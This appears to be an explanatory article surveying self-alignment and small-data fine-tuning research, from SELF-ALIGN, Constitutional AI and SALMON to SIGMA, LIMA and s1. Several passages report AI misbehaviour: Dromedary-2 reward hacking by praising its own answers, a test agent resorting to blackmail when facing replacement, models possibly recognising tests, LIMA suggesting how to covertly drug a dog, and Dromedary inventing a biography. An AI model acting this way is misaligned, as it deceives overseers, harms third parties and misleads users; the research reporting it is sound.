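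The worked examples show how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant first writes a passage labelled "internal thoughts", where it reasons that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge stops in 2021, so rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candour) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. It then tells the user that it cannot predict who will be president in 2025 and that Joe Biden held the office when its knowledge ended, and suggests checking a current source.

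The researchers wrote that example by hand, including the thoughts, and LLaMA had to continue the pattern for new questions. When asked to list the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, it wrote that this was a future event, named rule 12, and gave an answer that followed the president example almost word for word. A base model is good at continuing such patterns, so it can behave like an assistant before anyone has trained it to be one.

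LLaMA could name a rule and still break it. Sun and colleagues print a hand-picked example for each principle, and in one of them LLaMA responds to a request to share something positive from its day. It correctly explains that it is a static model with no senses, then reports that it has learned many new things today and helped many people.

A filter removed low-quality answers, which left about 71% of the prompts with an answer to train on:

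| Source of the prompts | Prompts generated | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 175 seeds from *Self-Instruct* | 267,597 | 191,628 |
| 20 red-teaming seeds | 99,121 | 67,250 |
| Total | 366,718 | 258,878 |

The third stage, "principle engraving", fine-tunes the original LLaMA-65B on these pairs using LoRA. Leaving the filter aside, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(t,\,y)\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,\,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

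Here $x$ is a generated question, $c$ is the text of the principles and examples, and $\pi_0$ is the base model, which produces a thought $t$ and an answer $y$. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, learns to give the same answer to the question without $c$ or $t$. It is therefore trained to behave by default as the base model did with the rules in its prompt. This also frees the 1,800 tokens for conversation. Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the prompted base model.

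But its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. The answers may have been short partly because the researchers had capped LLaMA's output at 256 tokens in the second stage. The fourth stage, "verbose cloning", tries to fix both problems. The researchers wrote a prompt describing an assistant that specialises in long, thorough replies, and used it to generate 358,777 fuller answers from the fine-tuned model. They then trained the original LLaMA-65B on those answers to make the final Dromedary.

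### Constitutional AI corrects an answer after writing it

Sun and colleagues took some of their principles from Constitutional AI (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method that Anthropic used to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Its "constitution" is also a short list of principles, but the model applies them after it has answered.

In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, the model says that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. It is then asked to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hacking. The model critiques and revises its answer four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers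 then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Next, this fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually one that has only been pretrained, is given both answers, a principle and a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the preference label, so an 80% probability for A is recorded as 80% rather than as a simple choice of A. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 of these comparisons and trained a reward model on them together with human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

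| | SELF-ALIGN | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the answers | Base model | Model already trained by RLHF to be helpful |
| Use of the principles | Before answering, the model chooses from all 16 | After answering, one random principle at a time |
| Human preference data | None | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes |

Constitutional AI starts from a helpful model because criticising and rewriting a text on request requires following instructions, which a base model does unreliably. Even the helpful model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision until the researchers added examples to its prompt. Starting from a helpful model also suited the experiment, which aimed to replace human labels for harm but keep those for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could also learn to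 be helpful without human feedback, but they left that to future work, and SELF-ALIGN is an attempt at it.

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers talk with the finished models and compare them. The workers preferred the constitutional model to one trained on human labels for harm, partly because it explained its objections, while the other model often just declined to answer. Bai and colleagues had told the workers to favour such explanations when two answers were equally harmless. This probably put the model trained on human labels at a disadvantage, because the people who labelled its training data had often rewarded evasion.

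Some findings cast doubt on how much the exact principles and critiques matter. Using more principles did not improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores, though the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made almost no difference. Telling a capable model to make its answer less harmful may have been enough.

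### How well did Dromedary do?

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on HHH Eval, a set of about 200 pairs of answers. The model must pick the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each pair. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. The last column gives ChatGPT's scores on HHH Eval and Vicuna-13B's on TruthfulQA.

| Test | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before stage four | Final Dromedary | ChatGPT or Vicuna |
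|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Eval: harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| HHH Eval: helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| HHH Eval: honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| HHH Eval: other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| HHH Eval: overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The rise in harmlessness from 0.71 to 0.91 is the best result, but each category of HHH Eval has only about 50 questions, so the model got roughly ten more right. In helpfulness and honesty, it gained about one question each. The test also measures only whether a model can recognise the better of two answers. Anthropic's researchers, who created the questions, had already found in 2022 that models could get well over 90% of them right, so they wrote 217 harder ones for *Constitutional AI*.

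Models trained as graders judged Dromedary's written answers on TruthfulQA. Its share of truthful answers was 15 points higher than the base model's, but its share of answers that were both truthful and informative was only eight points higher. Vicuna-13B, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored 0.84 with a fifth of the parameters, so on this test ChatGPT's answers were a much better source of supervision than LLaMA's own.

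Sun and colleagues also reported that Dromedary scored 69 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, higher than GPT-4. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the wording of each option. Sun and colleagues instead gave Dromedary one option at a time, in a prompt written as if by someone taking an exam who wanted to know whether the option was true or false, and ranked the options by the probability of "true". They took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report and did not retest GPT-4 this way. Some or all of Dromedary's lead may therefore come from the scoring method, so the result is weak evidence that Dromedary was more truthful.

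The fourth stage made Dromedary's answers longer and more informative and improved its scores on open-ended questions, but its overall score on HHH Eval fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Sun and colleagues call this drop a "verbose tax" but did not establish why it happened.

The test of open-ended conversation used the 80 questions from the Vicuna project, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dromedary beat Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose outputs were used to train Alpaca, but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did comparatively well on mathematics, coding and estimation, and poorly on writing and role play. In the main comparison, Dromedary's prompt included two sample conversations to improve its answers, one partly borrowed from Vicuna.

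Dromedary sometimes broke its rules even on questions like those in the five worked examples. The examples include a question about the weather and the question of who Zhiqing Sun is, each with a sample answer that admits ignorance. Yet when asked about today's weather in New York, Dromedary replied with the city's population and land area. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is, it invented a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun is the paper's first author and was then at Carnegie Mellon University.

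Both bad answers begin "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the worked example for rule 8, under which the model recites what it remembers from sources such as Wikipedia. So Dromedary seems to have applied that rule where rules 7 and 9 should have taken priority. Vicuna, which had no such list of rules, responded in both cases that it did not know.

### What the 300 lines leave out

The official count consists of 195 seeds, 16 principles and five worked examples, for a total of 216 items, some of which run to several lines. It includes 175 seeds that other people wrote for *Self-Instruct*. A project starting from nothing would have to write its own.

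The count also omits a larger set of 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project and used in the third stage. They were meant to teach Dromedary to identify itself correctly, so they probably had little effect on its harmlessness or truthfulness, but there are more than four times as many of them as there are counted items.

The researchers also wrote prompts to generate topics and questions, to introduce the assistant, to draw out longer answers and to run the tests. These prompts are short, but they reflect decisions people made by looking at the model's output, and a line count does not measure that supervision. For example, the researchers added the fourth stage because they read answers from the third and found them too brief.

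The count of fewer than 300 lines also leaves out what the researchers had learned from existing assistants. Dromedary had no teacher model, but the researchers knew what a successful assistant sounded like. They acknowledge drawing on *Constitutional AI* and the rules for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Their worked examples also use the stock phrase "As an AI language model", which appears in Vicuna's answers too, presumably from ChatGPT.

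The largest contribution missing from the line count is probably the text on which Meta trained LLaMA. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA refused about half of 100 harmful requests without any assistant training. Meta had trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release, so it is unlikely to have learned to refuse from ChatGPT. Many of its refusals were blunt statements that it did not understand or could not help, and such phrases are common online.

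Another test in the discussion below the post used Pythia 12B, also a base model. When its prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt opened with a sentence describing an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, though some of these refusals were also claims of incompetence. If one sentence can do this, a base model may not be learning much that is new from 16 principles and five examples.

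Research on newer models supports this. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity associated with the assistant character in two finished models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers strengthened the same pattern in the corresponding base models and had them describe themselves, they tended to write as helpful human characters. The study suggests that the assistant is built mainly on such characters and that later training adds traits such as being an AI.

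Today's base models may have even more of this hidden supervision. According to the developers' report on Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Someone who applied SELF-ALIGN to it could still write fewer than 300 lines, but it would be much less accurate to say the model was aligned "from scratch".

Sun and colleagues leave two important tests to future work. They ran no human evaluation, so no one outside the project had judged whether Dromedary was useful in practice. They also did not test the effect of adding or removing individual principles, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the five examples.

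### SALMON puts the principles into the reward model

SELF-ALIGN gives a model answers to copy but no way to improve on them. In October 2023 the same group added reinforcement learning in *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023). They built the new assistant, Dromedary-2, from the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, using six worked examples and 31 principles.

An ordinary reward model scores an answer by standards it absorbed from preference data. SALMON's reward model reads the standards along with the answer. To train it, Sun and colleagues had their fine-tuned model compare pairs of answers under one principle at a time. The score for principle $p$ is

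$$s_p = \log P_p(A) - \log P_p(B),$$

where $P_p(A)$ is the probability that the model picks answer $A$ under that principle. They averaged the scores over both orders of presentation, because models often favour whichever answer comes first or second.

Each training item then combined several principles, and the one with the largest difference between the two answers decided the label. For example, if conciseness favours $A$ by 0.3 and honesty favours $B$ by 1.2, the label is $B$. The researchers also reversed some principles at random, so an instruction to prefer the less honest answer would make the label $A$. Because the same two answers can have different labels, the scores of a reward model trained on such data have to depend on its instructions.

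This lets developers correct the reward model with a sentence. During early training, Dromedary-2 learned to raise its scores by praising its own answers. Developers usually collect more human preference data to fix such *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, but Sun and colleagues wrote a rule against it. When they planted a sentence of self-praise in the answers as a test, a reward model under ordinary helpfulness principles chose correctly only 17% of the time, down from 72%. With a rule against commenting on one's own response, it chose correctly 90% of the time.

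On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 and Meta's assistant, Llama 2 Chat 70B, scored 6.9. Dromedary-2 had also scored 6.9 before reinforcement learning with SALMON, so SALMON accounts for nearly all of the lead. Llama 2 Chat did better on AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, where it beat text-davinci-003 on 93% of prompts, compared with 88% for Dromedary-2. Even so, Dromedary-2 came close to a model for which Meta had collected more than a million human preferences.

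The project's comparison table lists Dromedary-2 as using six human demonstrations and no preference annotations. But its reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic and the same number from a Stanford collection. After that step, it agreed with people on 71.8% of Anthropic's test questions about helpfulness, and training on principles raised this to 72.1%. The principles made the reward model much easier to steer, but it had agreed with people on this test almost as often before it was trained on them.

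Dromedary-2 no longer generated its own questions either. About 150,000 came from existing collections, including 90,000 opening questions from ShareGPT. The zero in the table means that the researchers collected no new preferences, which saved them money. Repeating the work without other people's published data would cost much more.

According to the appendix, the base Llama 2 70B, with no assistant training, scored 0.91 for harmlessness on HHH Eval, the same as the original Dromedary after all four stages of training. Training with SALMON's harmlessness principles raised Llama 2's score only to 0.93. By mid-2023, a better base model could therefore do as well on this test without self-alignment as the original Dromedary had done with it.

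### SIGMA trains from a model specification

By 2026 leading developers had replaced short lists of principles with long documents, often called *model specifications* or constitutions, that describe how a model should behave and why. In *SIGMA* (October 2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University ask whether a model can use such a document to make itself safer. They place SELF-ALIGN and SALMON among the predecessors of their work.

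The experiments use Qwen 3.6-27B in several roles. As task designer, it receives a section of the specification and a short scenario, and writes two nearly identical dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody has authorised an action. For each dilemma, it also writes a rubric, a checklist for grading answers. As checker, it then rejects tasks that are inconsistent with the specification or too easy. This produced 7,137 pairs of tasks from 935 scenarios.

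Next, the model grades its own answers. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}}.$$

An answer's score is the share of rubric items it satisfies multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections it complies with. An answer that meets four of five rubric items and six of eight sections scores $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. Multiplying the two shares means that an answer cannot make up for ignoring the specification by doing well on the rubric. A simpler version uses SFT. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in its context, then trains on the best one that complies with every section.

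The training tasks were all single chat exchanges, but the improvement carried over to tests in which the model acts as an agent. In one, it manages a company's email, learns that it is about to be replaced, and has an opportunity to resort to blackmail or worse. The rate of such misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8% after SFT and to 9.0% after reinforcement learning. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using software tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 with no loss of performance on harmless tasks. But accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell slightly in the SFT version, from 85.2% to 82.0%.

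Zhang and colleagues also report that SIGMA did better than Constitutional AI. Their version of Constitutional AI used critique and revision but not the AI-made preferences, and its prompts were simpler and written by the model without the specification. The comparison therefore supports their whole procedure, including the way it builds tasks, but is weaker evidence about Constitutional AI as Anthropic ran it.

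They also varied the written document, which Sun and colleagues had not done, and found that its content clearly mattered in this case. A specification reduced to its headings worked less well than one with full explanations. A specification that covered only safety cut misconduct the most, but the model's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

SIGMA needs little new human writing beyond the specification, a list of 12 subject areas, three kinds of threat and the prompts that run the process. But Zhang and colleagues adapted the specification largely from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. They also started from Qwen 3.6-27B, which its developer had already trained as an assistant, whereas SELF-ALIGN's original aim was to start from a base model. They chose a model with this training because designing and grading the tasks requires strong reasoning.

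That reliance on the model's own judgement is also the main risk. Nobody outside the loop checks the grades, so if the model misreads the specification, the error can affect the tasks, rubrics and rewards. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same process could reinforce flawed or narrow values in the specification. They tried only one round of self-training. They also note that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so the measured drop in misconduct could be larger than the drop in real use.

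## Are a thousand good examples enough?

In *LIMA*, published the same year as SELF-ALIGN, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) cut the number of training examples instead of having the model write them. They fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on just 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. People rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of test prompts.

Later studies largely agree that about a thousand examples can teach a strong base model to answer like an assistant. Sets this small help less with mathematics, and a stronger model wrote the examples used in several of the most striking recent results.

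### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues, who worked at Meta and three universities, wanted varied questions answered in a consistent voice. They took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange's network of sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Another 50 examples came from a collection of academic language tasks. They wrote the last 200 themselves.

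To be included, a Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10 from the site's users and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters. The researchers also filtered out answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers, because an assistant would not normally write that way. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, since early tests suggested that a uniform format helped.

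The count of 1,000 examples leaves out some human judgement, as Dromedary's count of 300 lines did. During training, the model's answers got better even as it got worse at predicting unseen text, so the researchers could not use that usual sign of overtraining to decide when to stop. They picked the final version by hand, using 50 further prompts.

### How good was LIMA?

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which had 52 times as many training examples. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts.

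The researchers also marked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and failed six. LIMA's answers met the requirements for 16 of 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine.

The test prompts probably resembled the training data more than prompts written by outsiders would have. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups left shared assumptions in the data. The comparisons also measured how appealing an answer was in general, and Gudibande and colleagues' student models did well on that kind of test even when their knowledge was poor.

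LIMA was less reliable on safety. Thirteen of its training examples showed how to refuse all or part of a harmful or offensive request and explain why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog without arousing suspicion, it suggested a drug. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but LIMA may have learned how to refuse without learning to recognise every request it should refuse.

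### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues took LIMA's success as strong support for their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Some of their smaller experiments show that a model can learn a format from few examples. LIMA was trained on 1,000 single-exchange examples, and 15 of its 42 replies failed in ten live conversations. The researchers then added 30 sample dialogues and retrained the model from the start. After that, one reply in 46 failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. As few as six examples could determine whether the model was able to write text with a complex structure at all. By contrast, training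 a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not make its answers more helpful, as graded by ChatGPT.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they provide little evidence about knowledge, which the researchers did not test separately. It would count against the hypothesis if a skill kept improving as the training set grew, long after the model had learned the format, or if a base model given only the stylistic part of an assistant's training still performed worse than the assistant.

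Even such results might not be decisive, because the hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics, including Lambert, take it to predict that performance will level off after a little training. If performance kept improving, a defender could reply that the extra data only brought out more of an ability that was already there.

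### Did the examples have to be hand-picked?

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, trained two of MosaicML's open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples. For comparison, they used MosaicML's own training sets of 59,300 and 56,200 examples, which mostly have short answers to factual questions. They tested the resulting models on 34 academic benchmarks and had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

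On the benchmarks, models trained on a small random sample did as well as those trained on the full set. MPT-30B needed only 1,000 of its 56,200 examples, and MPT-7B needed 5,000 of its 59,300. Training on LIMA's examples improved both base models, but less than training on MosaicML's data did, and the LIMA-trained MPT-30B was especially weak at reading comprehension.

The result was reversed when GPT-4 was the judge. The LIMA version of MPT-30B won 79.5% of comparisons with the version trained on the random thousand, and 60.7% with the version trained on all 56,200 examples. Both small sets worked, but training on LIMA's examples led to long answers with bullet points, while training on MosaicML's led to short answers of the kind that score well on the benchmarks.

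GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA versions when the prompts came from MosaicML's own test data, which suggests that it was responding to style. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may favor longer answers, but they did not test for this. They also trained each model only once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary by chance.

Combining the two small sets gave most of the benefits of both. MPT-30B came very close to its full-data benchmark scores after training on 1,000 examples of each kind. GPT-4 preferred this version to the LIMA-only one 46.7% of the time, close to an even split.

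### Does length make an example good?

If judges rate long answers higher, a crude way to build a training set is to collect the longest ones. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) kept only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and trained Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 rated the resulting assistant better than a version trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and worse in 28.3%, and the rest were ties.

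GPT-3.5 had rated most of the long answers 3.5 out of 5 for quality, below the 4.5 needed for inclusion in AlpaGasus, an earlier selection of the best Alpaca examples. So a simple rule that ignores quality could match or beat careful selection by hand.

However, the lead over LIMA did not hold in every comparison. The table shows MT-Bench scores and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

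| Base model | AlpacaEval 2 wins: LIMA | AlpacaEval 2 wins: longest Alpaca | MT-Bench: LIMA | MT-Bench: longest Alpaca | Length of the longest-Alpaca model's AlpacaEval answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.95 | 3.96 | 33% longer than LIMA's |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.18 | 5.80 | 22% shorter |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.6% | 4.8% | 5.18 | 5.32 | About the same |

With Llama 2 7B, the base model used for the headline result, the model trained on long answers had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained on LIMA's examples, but it also wrote noticeably longer answers. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the two models' answers were similar in length on the prompts used for the headline comparison. With Mistral 7B, the model trained on long answers won slightly more often even though it wrote less than LIMA's. A preference for length therefore cannot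 explain all the results, but they don't show a clear winner either.

Zhao and colleagues ran further checks for length bias. When they made models trained on all of Alpaca or on AlpaGasus write longer answers, the judges still preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers. They also collected 425 judgements from people told to ignore length, and the model trained on the longest answers beat the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. These checks are good evidence that Alpaca's longest answers make better training material than the whole collection, but none of them included LIMA, so they don't show whether those answers are also better than LIMA's.

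Rewriting the answers brought a much bigger improvement. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise each of the 1,000 long answers and write a better version, which is distillation on a small scale. Across the three base models, the judge then preferred the new assistant in 59.9% of comparisons and LIMA's in 20.2%.

### Scoring examples automatically

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on sets of 6,000 examples. When they drew from a pool of mixed quality that included Alpaca, choosing the longest answers instead of random ones raised the MT-Bench score from 4.93 to 5.65. In a cleaner pool, it raised the score only from 5.84 to 5.94. Choosing long answers probably works mainly by avoiding careless ones, so it helps less when the pool contains few of them.

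Liu and colleagues' own method, DEITA, scores examples for complexity and quality. They began with 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times to make it harder. ChatGPT then scored all six versions side by side, because it tended to give similar marks when scoring examples one at a time. The researchers trained a small model to predict these scores and repeated the process for the quality of answers. DEITA multiplies each example's complexity and quality scores, then selects examples from the highest result down, skipping any that are too similar to one already selected.

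DEITA chose 6,000 examples from the cleaner pool of 300,000, and a model trained on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for one trained on a random 6,000. Training on only 3,000 chosen examples worked about as well as training on the entire pool, and beyond a certain point adding more lowered the score.

LIMA's examples scored just 4.29 in the same comparison, well below randomly chosen examples. This need not contradict *LIMIT*, which compared LIMA's examples with different data. MosaicML's examples had short, factual answers, whereas the cleaner pool here consisted largely of ChatGPT conversations. DEITA also had six times as many examples as LIMA, and MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, which LIMA's original 1,000 examples did not contain.

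### When the rest of the data is good too

Much of the early evidence for small sets comes from discarding most of Alpaca, where many examples may not have been worth keeping. *RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested small selections from both Alpaca and a better collection. Its method chooses new examples at every training step, using a small network that estimates how much each example would help the model at that point. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with the model's improvement on validation questions as the reward.

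Llama 3.2 3B averaged 55.5% on three benchmarks after training on Alpaca with RAISE for 1% of the usual steps, compared with 54.3% after training on the full dataset. With Qwen 2.5 3B, even a random 1% of Alpaca slightly outperformed the full set.

Lv and colleagues then compared six ways of choosing examples from Tülu 3, a higher-quality public collection, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. The average in this table covers four benchmarks, including the two shown.

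| Training data | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 63.4% | 42.6% |
| Random 1% | 58.3% | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| RAISE, 1% | 59.7% | 64.2% | 48.6% |
| RAISE, 5% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 58.8% |
| All of Tülu 3 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 54.7% |

No method using 1% of the data matched the full set's average. RAISE came closest, with about 59% of the full set's improvement over the base model and about half of its improvement in mathematics. At 5%, RAISE and one other method overtook the full set. But RAISE used validation questions from the same benchmarks to choose its examples, so it could select for what the tests would cover.

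RAISE doesn't save computing either. Lv and colleagues estimate that selecting the data this way takes about 1.9 times as much computing as training on all of it. A developer would make up for that only by reusing the chosen examples.

The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed within a point of the base model's at every size in the table, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The mathematics score rose by 12 points with the full set but by only two with a random 1%, so the model was still gaining from data well beyond the first 1%.

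### Thirty thousand examples from GPT-4o

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to favour small sets again. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 30,000 difficult examples and compared it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant, which was trained on more than 10 million. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, the PiKa model won 32.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's assistant won 28.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging prompts, the PiKa model won 33.5% against an older GPT-4 and Meta's assistant won 24.5%.

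OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the PiKa data. It took on the role of an expert in a field such as medicine or engineering, wrote a demanding question, and produced several answers. A separate reward model then selected the best answer. GPT-4o was also the main judge in the tests. PiKa kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2 when GPT-5 or GPT-4.1-mini judged instead, so the result does not depend on GPT-4o favouring its own style, though all three judges come from OpenAI.

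In two experiments with 10,000 examples, changing the model that wrote them lowered the adjusted win rate more than making the questions easier did, although Yin and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The rate fell from 31.0% to 14.6% when Llama 3 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o and the questions stayed just as hard. It fell only to 21.9% when GPT-4o rewrote the questions to be much easier and answered them itself. PiKa is an efficient form of distillation, and its count of 30,000 examples omits the supervision that went into GPT-4o.

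Meta's assistant also remained well ahead on tests with fixed answers. It scored 71.7% on GSM8K, compared with 52.8% for PiKa, and 67.8% on MMLU, compared with 62.9%. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap in mathematics to the small share of mathematical questions in their data.

### A thousand examples of reasoning

In early 2025, two groups used equally small sets to teach models to reason at length. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini reasoning model write out its working for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

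They also controlled how long the model reasoned, using a technique they call *budget forcing*. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question and counted three.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
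| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Training on 1,000 examples raised s1's score from eight correct answers to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The student model trained on 800,000 of R1's solutions got about 22 right, so the larger set still had a clear advantage on this test. On MATH, which is easier and where the starting model was already strong, 1,000 examples brought nearly all of the improvement that 800,000 did.

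Selection mattered more here than in *LIMIT*. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or diversity, lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average, while training on the whole pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain. An AI grader judged that only 53.6% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but as with *Self-Instruct*, the model could learn a way of working from examples that contained mistakes.

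In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and used increasingly capable models to filter out the easier ones, until 817 remained. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They compare these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier fine-tuned models that used about a hundred times as much data. The 6.5% is a low baseline, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME in the s1 tests without any added reasoning examples.

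Ye and colleagues extend the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning. They propose that the number of examples a model needs depends on how much relevant knowledge it gained in pretraining and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task. By their figures, Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as much text as Llama 2 trained on across all subjects. This increase would explain why a few hundred examples could work in 2025 when they might not have in 2023.

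*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly concludes from s1 that reasoning ability is already latent in a model's pretrained weights. But s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had been through its developer's assistant training as well as pretraining, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two supplied the ability.

The teacher model also made a difference. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's and which Muennighoff and colleagues call the better model. A thousand examples were enough for a large improvement, but the models that wrote them had already learned to reason at much greater expense.

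### Which skills need more than a small set?

Of these studies, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests the superficial alignment hypothesis most directly. It isolates the shallow part of what alignment changes in a model and adds only that part to the base model. The resulting model was safe and free of toxic language on the study's tests, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so alignment had changed more than style for mathematics and truthfulness.

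The shallow changes in the safety result came from a model that had already had its full alignment training, so the result does not mean that a handful of examples would have the same effect. LIMA's 13 safety examples, for example, were not enough.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to make the question more precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce a result. The paper notes that supporters of the hypothesis have offered different kinds of evidence. Some adapt models with little data, some change few parameters, and some only steer the model while it is running. A measure based on information could put all three on the same scale. The question would then be how much information a base model needs to do a given task well, and the answer could vary by task.

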